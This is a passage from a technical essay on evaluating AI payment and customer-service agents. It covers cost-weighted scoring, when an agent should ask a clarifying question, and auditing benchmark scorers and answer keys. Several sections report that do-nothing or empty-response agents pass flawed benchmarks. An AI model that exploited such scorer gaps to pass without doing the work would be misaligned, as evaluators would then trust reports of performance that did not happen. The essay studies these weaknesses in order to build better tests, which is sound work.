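Under any weighted sum, an agent can offset a payment to a stranger by having enough fewer dates rejected. A bank that doesn't want this trade-off can set a hard limit, for example by rejecting any agent with more than five wrong payees in 1,000 calls. Agent A would pass and agent B would fail, no matter how few of B's dates were rejected.

*Inquesto Score* (Baali and Raj, 2026) tests agents that handle billing questions by phone, with 306 simulated calls for each of 13 configurations. Every type of failure has a fixed severity from S1, for cosmetic faults, to S5, for critical ones such as giving an impostor access to an account. A call passes if the caller's goal is met and nothing at S3 or above occurs, so good performance elsewhere can't compensate for an S5 event. The scorer counts S1 and S2 events and reports them separately, and they don't lower the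 score.

Scores depend heavily on where the limit is set. A reply that takes more than three seconds is an S3 event, the same level as refusing service to a genuine customer. When Baali and Raj raised the limit to S4, so that slow replies no longer failed a call, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 19 to 65. It moved from joint tenth place to second, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from sixth to first, although Baali and Raj describe the order of the agents as stable.

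A hard limit also doesn't distinguish between errors on the same side of it. Under the S3 limit, a slow reply and an impostor's access to an account each count as one failed call. With a limit of five wrong payees, agent A passes, but so would an agent with two wrong payees and 400 rejected dates. The bank can use the limit to exclude agents and the mean cost to compare the rest. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average for a similar reason.

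### Scoring an agent that asks first

So far, each agent has had to pay someone, but a careful assistant told to "Pay Ruiz $1,250" might instead ask which Ruiz the customer means. Pass-or-fail grading often discourages this, including on the Berkeley leaderboard. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that because a request for clarification earns no credit, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

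The cost matrix can include asking as a third decision. Suppose a question costs $0.50, roughly a minute of the customer's time at $30 an hour, and the customer always answers correctly:

| Decision | Customer means Dana | Customer means Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Dana | $0 | $625 |
| Pay Daniel | $625 | $0 |
| Ask | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The rule for choosing comes from C. K. Chow, who studied classifiers that can decline to classify a case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it as declining when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the cost of declining. For payments, the agent should ask when

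chance of error × cost of the error > cost of asking

Agent A pays the wrong person in 0.2 percent of calls. If that rate applies to a $1,250 payment, the expected loss is 0.002 × $625 = $1.25, which is more than the $0.50 cost of asking, so the agent should ask. For a $20 payment, the expected loss is 0.002 × $10 = $0.02, so the agent should pay without asking. At this error rate, asking is worthwhile for payments above $500.

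The risk varies by request. Suppose both of agent A's wrong payees, but none of its 48 slips, occurred among 50 requests with two plausible recipients. The next table shows agent A's total cost for 1,000 requests under three ways of scoring a question to the customer. The first treats the question as a missed payment and charges a $50 late fee. In the other two, a simulated customer answers and the agent then pays the right person, but it still makes its 48 slips.

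| Agent A's behavior | Question counts as a missed payment | Question is free | Question costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | $1,298 | $1,298 | $1,298 |
| Asks about the 50 ambiguous requests | $2,548 | $48 | $73 |
| Asks about every request | $50,000 | $48 | $548 |

In the first column, the agent that asks sensible questions receives twice the penalty of the one that guesses, so the score penalizes caution. If questions carry no penalty, an agent that interrupts every customer scores as well as one that asks only when the request is unclear. Only the last column ranks the three behaviors sensibly.

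Charging for each question also penalizes questions whose answers wouldn't help. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate how much a question is expected to improve the final decision, and have the agent ask only if the improvement is greater than the question's cost. Asking "Which Ruiz?" when the agent is 90 percent sure is worth $62.50. Asking whether the memo should read "March rent" or "Rent for March" is worth nothing because either will do, so the agent loses the $0.50 it is charged for asking.

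Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this rule accounts for the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. With a low penalty per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they tried. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

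The $0.50 is a simplification. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate costs to interrupting a person, to the time the person spends answering, and to each period that a task stays unfinished. If the customer doesn't see the question for two days and the rent is late, the $50 late fee is part of the cost of delay. The paper also shows that when several agents share one person, the right time to ask depends on the other agents' questions. A fixed price is probably adequate for a customer with one assistant, but not for a bank employee who answers questions from twenty.

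A bank may also be unable to assign a monetary value to annoying its customers. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives that don't require one. The bank can set a maximum average loss on the payments the agent makes without asking, and have it ask as rarely as that limit allows. Or it can fix the share of payments the agent must make without asking, such as 95 percent, and minimize the losses on those. With both alternatives, as with Chow's rule, the agent asks about the requests with the highest expected loss.

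Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score questions without using prices at all. Their 300 programming and database tasks each have several gaps that the agent can fill only by asking. The score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, with precision, the share of its questions that address a real gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

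An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7 percent when it had all the information, but 39.3 percent when it had to ask for what was missing. It resolved 61.2 percent of the gaps, compared with 14.0 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models may well do better. Ask-F1 weights all gaps equally, which is a weakness for payments because failing to ask about the payee counts the same as failing to ask about the memo.

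A test of whether an agent asks questions at the right time also needs requests that it should carry out without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act. The bank could use the same request twice, once with two saved payees named Ruiz and once with only one.

The tester should tell the agent the penalty for asking a question, because agents adjust to it. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.9 percent when its instructions described the user as a supervisor and 56 percent when they described a busy executive, but it gained more from each question it asked the executive. If the agent doesn't know the penalty, the test partly measures how well it guesses it.

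### Are the weights arbitrary?

One objection to weighted scores is that somebody has to choose the weights. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) acknowledges that estimating how much each error matters is difficult and subjective, and that a doctor and a patient may give different estimates for the same diagnosis. A company could also pick weights that favor its own product. For example, Agent B's developer could make Agent B win by counting a wrong payee as three slips.

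Pass-or-fail scoring still involves a choice of weights, because it gives every error the same one. When all the weights in He and colleagues' formula for weighted error are equal, it becomes the ordinary average error. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of a criminal sentencing system that aims for the highest accuracy. Such a system treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which conflicts with most legal and ethical principles. For payments to strangers, a weight of 1 is much further off than a weight of 625, even though 625 may be wrong by a factor of five.

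Equal weights have one advantage in that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. A developer can get much of the same protection by fixing the weights before the test and publishing the break-even. Readers can agree that a payment to a stranger is worse than 3.5 rejected dates without accepting the $625 estimate. If the break-even had been 400, the ranking would depend on that disputed estimate, and the developer should report that the agents are too close to separate.

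For general benchmarks, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* instead proposes stating a confidence level *t* in the instructions and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. Answering then benefits a model only if its confidence is above *t*, and the test is fair even if *t* is somewhat arbitrary. The paper argues that penalties based on real harm are impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

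A bank, however, knows the application and can estimate the harm. For the $1,250 payment, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above $0.50 / $625, or 0.08 percent. That corresponds to a *t* of 99.92 percent and a penalty of 1,249 points. The highest level the paper suggests is 90 percent, with a penalty of 9. That level may suit trivia questions, but an agent that followed it would pay Dana Ruiz without asking when it had almost a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

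### What to report

Developers should publish the pass rate, the number of errors at each severity level and the weighted cost together. The pass rate measures how often customers get what they asked for without a retry or correction, but the weighted cost is the better guide for choosing an agent. A bank with different prices or safeguards can recalculate the cost from the error counts if the developer also publishes the prices, the number of questions the agent asked and the largest single loss.

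The recalculation can change the decision. Suppose a bank already asks customers to confirm the payee of every payment, at $0.50 each, and they catch every wrong payee. Agent A then costs $500 + $48 = $548 for 1,000 payments, and agent B costs $500 + $20 = $520, so the bank should choose B. But B is cheaper only if customers catch more than 99.4 percent of wrong payees, which seems unlikely when they see the same question with every payment.

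## Testing the scorer

A scorer consists of rules and an answer key, and either can be wrong. Before using one to choose an agent, a developer should compare its results with human judgments, insert errors to see whether it detects them, vary the weights, and check that the test has enough calls to reveal rare errors.

### Comparing verdicts with people's

For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, three reviewers read the full records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks, spending about 11 minutes on each task, and judged whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5 percent).

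| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| τ²-bench | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The first two benchmarks score mostly by fixed rules and the other two use a language model as a judge, so both methods can fail. The rates are rough because the audit covered only one agent per benchmark.

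On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were false fails and three were false passes. In one false fail, a customer who was canceling two flight reservations asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key required 1628, which included the cost of the canceled flights. The audit mislabels this example as a retail task, although it concerns flights.

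In one false pass, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without starting either return. It passed because the expected outcome was also an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found the same weakness in the original τ-bench. An agent that returned only empty responses outperformed one built on GPT-4o. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks, because the right outcome in the tasks it passed was to change nothing.

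A developer should run a do-nothing agent through every test, because it can pass any test where the right outcome is no action. For example, if a customer with a balance of $300 asks to pay Dana Ruiz $1,250, the right outcome is no payment. The scorer should also require the agent to explain why it didn't pay, so that an agent that does nothing fails the test.

A judge's verdicts can also change from one run to the next. Over 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same agent, scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each of the 95 tasks had passed or failed at random, independently and with the same chance of passing, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points. The judge writes new criteria for each task in every run, but the agent also started afresh each time, so the spread combines variation from both. A developer can measure the judge's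 variation alone by having it score the same saved runs several times.

The researchers who did the audit also promote their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. It checks the final records with fixed rules and uses a model only to judge qualities such as how clear a confirmation is. They report that it agreed with human reviewers on 401 of 420 results, or 95.5 percent, and that it wrongly failed the agent in the other 19. The design is sensible and resembles the one suggested earlier for the rent payment. But the tasks and most of the agents differ from those in the audit, so the figures don't show that Tool-Veritas is more accurate than the other four benchmarks.

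### Errors in the answer key

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks by hand in *SABER*. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the reference agent gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. The scorer therefore passed an agent that wrongly issued the certificate and failed one that followed the policy.

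Many instructions were also incomplete. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues found gaps like this in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They corrected the key, completed the instructions and ran three models again on the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
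|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first, so a bank that used the original ranking could have chosen the wrong model. However, the scores are averages of only three runs, and some of the gains come from the clearer instructions.

These errors persisted in τ²-bench. For τ³-bench, Barres and colleagues list more than 75 task fixes, so a developer who compares scores from before and after March 2026 should check which version of the benchmark produced each score.

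Error rates in answer keys vary widely. For *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), two annotators checked 507 reference entries and judged 496 correct. The other 11 had minor inconsistencies, such as "Chennai" where the user had named Velachery, a neighborhood of the city. That difference would matter for a delivery.

*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of models for transit kiosks, reports the audit of its answer key field by field. An independent annotator confirmed 38 of 38 routes, 36 of 38 fares and 49 of 50 outcomes. One of the two disputed fares was a real error, because the key gave the fare for two adults when the case called for one. A bank could report an audit of its own answer key the same way, with separate figures for payees, amounts, dates and memos.

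Models can help find such errors. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software setup. In a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks that experts had already reviewed, this found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. One scoring script checked for drug names although the instructions asked for chemical formulas written as text. An audit of 50 tasks in another benchmark cost less than $15. The method does not cover agents whose actions have irreversible real-world effects, such as purchases, so a bank would have to test it on simulated payments first.

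### Planting a wrong argument

Natural errors may be too rare to show whether a scorer catches them, but a tester can create as many as needed. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had seven models attempt the same tasks twice with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one of the two runs, software replaced one argument in the model's first call with a wrong value that still fit the schema, such as Manchester for London or another patient's number. The model then continued with the result of the altered call. This produced 1,085 pairs of runs.

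Gurram ran several scorers on the same pairs. One was a rule-based validator that compared the calls, records and final answer with the correct ones, and another was a panel of three language models that voted on the answer.

| Scorer | Failed only the altered run | Failed only the clean run | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based validator | 286 pairs | 47 pairs | +22.0 points |
| Panel of three models | 118 pairs | 91 pairs | +2.5 points |

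The change is the difference between the two counts, divided by 1,085. The validator's error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The panel's rose from 67.2 to 69.7 percent, which could be due to chance. A simpler scorer that looked for words from the reference text reported fewer errors after the planted one, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain those words.

The gap between 22 and 2.5 points has several causes besides the choice between rules and models. The judges never saw the correct values. Their reference text was a description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether the temperature in an answer was right. They also marked two-thirds of the clean runs as failures, which left fewer passes that a planted error could change to a fail.

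The validator automatically fails a run if the agent never repeats the altered call with the right argument. This was the first fault it found in 157 of the 286 pairs. But in 135 of those, the final answer also contained information that the correct result didn't support, so most of these failures reflect real harm to the answer.

The experiment is a good reason to give a model judge the correct values, as Xu and colleagues did for PluginEval, but it doesn't show that rules are always better than model judges. Human reviewers need the correct values too. Gurram's three annotators, who saw the same descriptions as the judges, agreed closely with one another but only moderately with the validator. An adjudicator checked the 18 disagreements against the correct tool results, sided with the validator on 16 and found the other two unclear.

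The size of the increase also depends on the agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no argument to change. A developer who wants to test only the scorer can alter saved calls and score them again without running an agent.

### Near misses and harmless changes

In *Veritas* (unrelated to Tool-Veritas), Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested τ²-bench's scorer on 146 airline and banking tasks. They altered each reference solution by removing a step or changing one argument to a neighboring value, which should make the task fail. They also made harmless changes, such as adding a read-only call, which should not make it fail.

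The scorer handled every version correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near miss and caught 53 percent of near misses on average. On the remaining 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database check. The scorer never rejected a harmless change, but the changes were simple and don't show whether it would reject a reworded memo.

Zhang and colleagues found that another benchmark's scorer compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

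In another test, on 500 tasks, MCP-Atlas's model judge changed its verdict on 72 when given identical input twice and rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. Its instructions allowed numbers to be off by up to 5 percent, but on 100 tasks it failed numbers that were 4 percent off, and on 40 it passed numbers that were 6 percent off. These errors are another reason to compare amounts by fixed rules.

A scorer is also faulty if it takes its expected values from the agent's own run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that 76 of its 135 automatically produced checks referred only to values from the run itself. If the agent looks up "D. Ruiz" by mistake and pays that account, a check that the payment matches the lookup will pass even though the payment went to the wrong account. The paper's remedy is to set the expected values in advance from the reference solution.

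For the rent payment, a small test set could contain these cases:

| Change to the reference run | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Memo "Rent for March" or "Rent, March 2027" | Pass |
| Amount 1250.00 | Pass |
| An extra look at the customer's balance | Pass |
| Date "03/01/2027", then "2027-03-01" after an error | Pass, with a formatting slip on record |
| Date "03/01/2027" and no second attempt | Fail, formatting slip |
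| Account 40718832 or 40718824 | Fail, wrong value |
| Account 51190467, another saved payee | Fail, wrong value |
| Amount 12500 or 125 | Fail, wrong value |
| Amount 1251 | Fail, wrong value with weight 0 |
| Currency "EUR" | Fail, wrong value |
| Date "2027-01-03" | Fail, wrong value |
| Memo that mentions the customer's illness | Fail, disclosure |
| The correct payment made twice | Fail, extra payment |
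| The correct payment and another to 40718832 | Fail, extra payment |
| No calls at all | Fail, no payment |

The developer should check the label and the weight as well as the verdict. A scorer that fails both 40718832 and "03/01/2027" but labels both as formatting slips would pass a test that checks only verdicts, even though it would give a payment to a stranger a weight of $1.

Software can generate many more near misses. Changing one digit of 40718823 gives 72 other numbers, and swapping two different neighboring digits gives six more. If the scorer checks final records, all 78 accounts should exist in the simulated bank. Otherwise the bank will reject the payment, and the test will fail without showing whether the scorer compares payees.

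The test set also needs testing. Zhang and colleagues delete one check from a scorer at a time and confirm that the scorer then gives the wrong verdict on at least one case. If the developer switches off the currency comparison and every verdict is still as expected, no case in the set tests currencies.

### Varying the weights

The weights are estimates, so the developer should recalculate the scores across each weight's plausible range. In this example, a slip could cost $1 to $5 and a wrong payee $125 to $1,250. In the earlier comparison, agent A made 48 slips and paid two wrong payees, while agent B made 20 slips and paid ten wrong payees. A new agent, C, makes 448 slips but pays only one wrong payee.

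| Cost of a slip | Cost of a wrong payee | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $125 | $298 | $1,270 | $573 |
| $1 | $625 | $1,298 | $6,270 | $1,073 |
| $1 | $1,250 | $2,548 | $12,520 | $1,698 |
| $5 | $125 | $490 | $1,350 | $2,365 |

A beats B in every row, as expected from the break-even ratio of 3.5. C comes first, second or last depending on the prices. The developer can report that A is better than B, but can't report where C ranks until the bank has better estimates.

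Severity levels need the same check. A narrowly leads under Rabanser and colleagues' weights, but raising the weight for a low-severity error from 0.25 to 0.30 puts B ahead, with 16 points of weighted error to A's 16.4. A ranking isn't worth publishing if a change of 0.05 in a weight chosen by judgment can reverse it.

Matching rules and answer keys can also change the results. Gurram individually changed 20 of the validator's rules, such as how it treats different time formats. The models' overall accuracy of 46.8 percent never changed by more than 2.7 points, and their ranking stayed the same. Replacing the answer key had a much larger effect. Gurram had derived the key from the users' requests because the benchmark's task files contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks. With those files as the key, accuracy fell to 27.5 percent and the ranking changed. At least in this case, a developer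 with limited time would have done better to check the key than to refine the matching rules.

### How many calls are enough

A test with no wrong payees doesn't prove that the agent never makes this error. If the true rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, the developer can set this chance to 5 percent:

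(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 300 calls, *p* is 0.0099, so a clean test of 300 payments only rules out rates above about 1 in 100, with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean calls. Dividing 3 by the number of calls gives a good approximation of *p*.

| Calls with no wrong payee | Highest plausible rate | Expected loss per call at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | $18.45 |
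| 300 | 0.99% | $6.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | $1.87 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | $0.62 |

The last column multiplies the rate by the $625 cost of a wrong payee. After 300 clean calls, the agent could still lose about as much per call as agent B, which lost $6.27. If one wrong payee turns up, the test needs about 4,700 calls in total to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Error rates measured from small counts are also imprecise. Agent A's two wrong payees in 1,000 calls are consistent with a true rate from 0.02 to 0.7 percent, and agent B's ten are consistent with 0.5 to 1.8 percent. If both agents had the same true rate, 12 errors would split at least as unevenly as two and ten about 4 percent of the time. A is probably the safer agent, but its advantage could be much smaller than the measured difference.

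Repeating the same requests adds less information than testing new ones, because failures tend to recur on the same items, as they did in Chen and colleagues' reruns of the Berkeley leaderboard. Ten runs of 300 requests shouldn't count as 3,000 independent calls. The requests also need to resemble the bank's real traffic. For example, 3,000 correct payments to customers' landlords would provide little evidence about payments to new suppliers with similar names.

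By the same formula, a scorer that rejects all 300 planted wrong accounts probably has a false-pass rate below 1 percent for that kind of error. These tests take little compute because no model has to run. But swapped digits don't represent every way to pay the wrong person, so the planted errors should also include wrongly chosen payees.

### Agreement by argument

The worse of two scorers can have the higher overall rate of agreement with human reviewers. Suppose reviewers check agent B's 1,000 payments and find 20 badly formatted dates and ten wrong payees. Two scorers grade the same payments. The lenient one misses all ten wrong payees but makes no other mistakes. The strict one catches every error but also fails 100 harmless memos, at a cost of $1 each.

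| | Lenient scorer | Strict scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers | 99% | 90% |
| Wrong payees caught | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Badly formatted dates caught | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct memos accepted | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Total cost reported | $20 | $6,370 |

The lenient scorer accepts all 1,000 memos and has the higher agreement, but it reports a cost of $20 when the true cost is $6,270. The strict scorer's total is only $100 too high. One false pass on a payee leaves $625 out of the total, while one false fail on a memo adds $1. The developer should therefore report agreement separately for each argument, giving the share of real errors the scorer caught and the share of correct values it accepted.

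A false fail on a payee is also expensive, because it wrongly adds $625 to an agent's cost. But developers usually read the failures when they investigate a low score, so they are likely to find the error. They have less reason to read calls that passed, so a payment to a stranger can go unnoticed there. Reviewers should therefore check a sample of passed calls too.

A random sample would contain too few wrong payees to reliably measure what share of them the scorer catches. Reviewers would expect to find only one among 100 of agent B's payments. The developer has to estimate the catch rate for payees mainly from planted errors, and should publish it separately from the figures for real calls.
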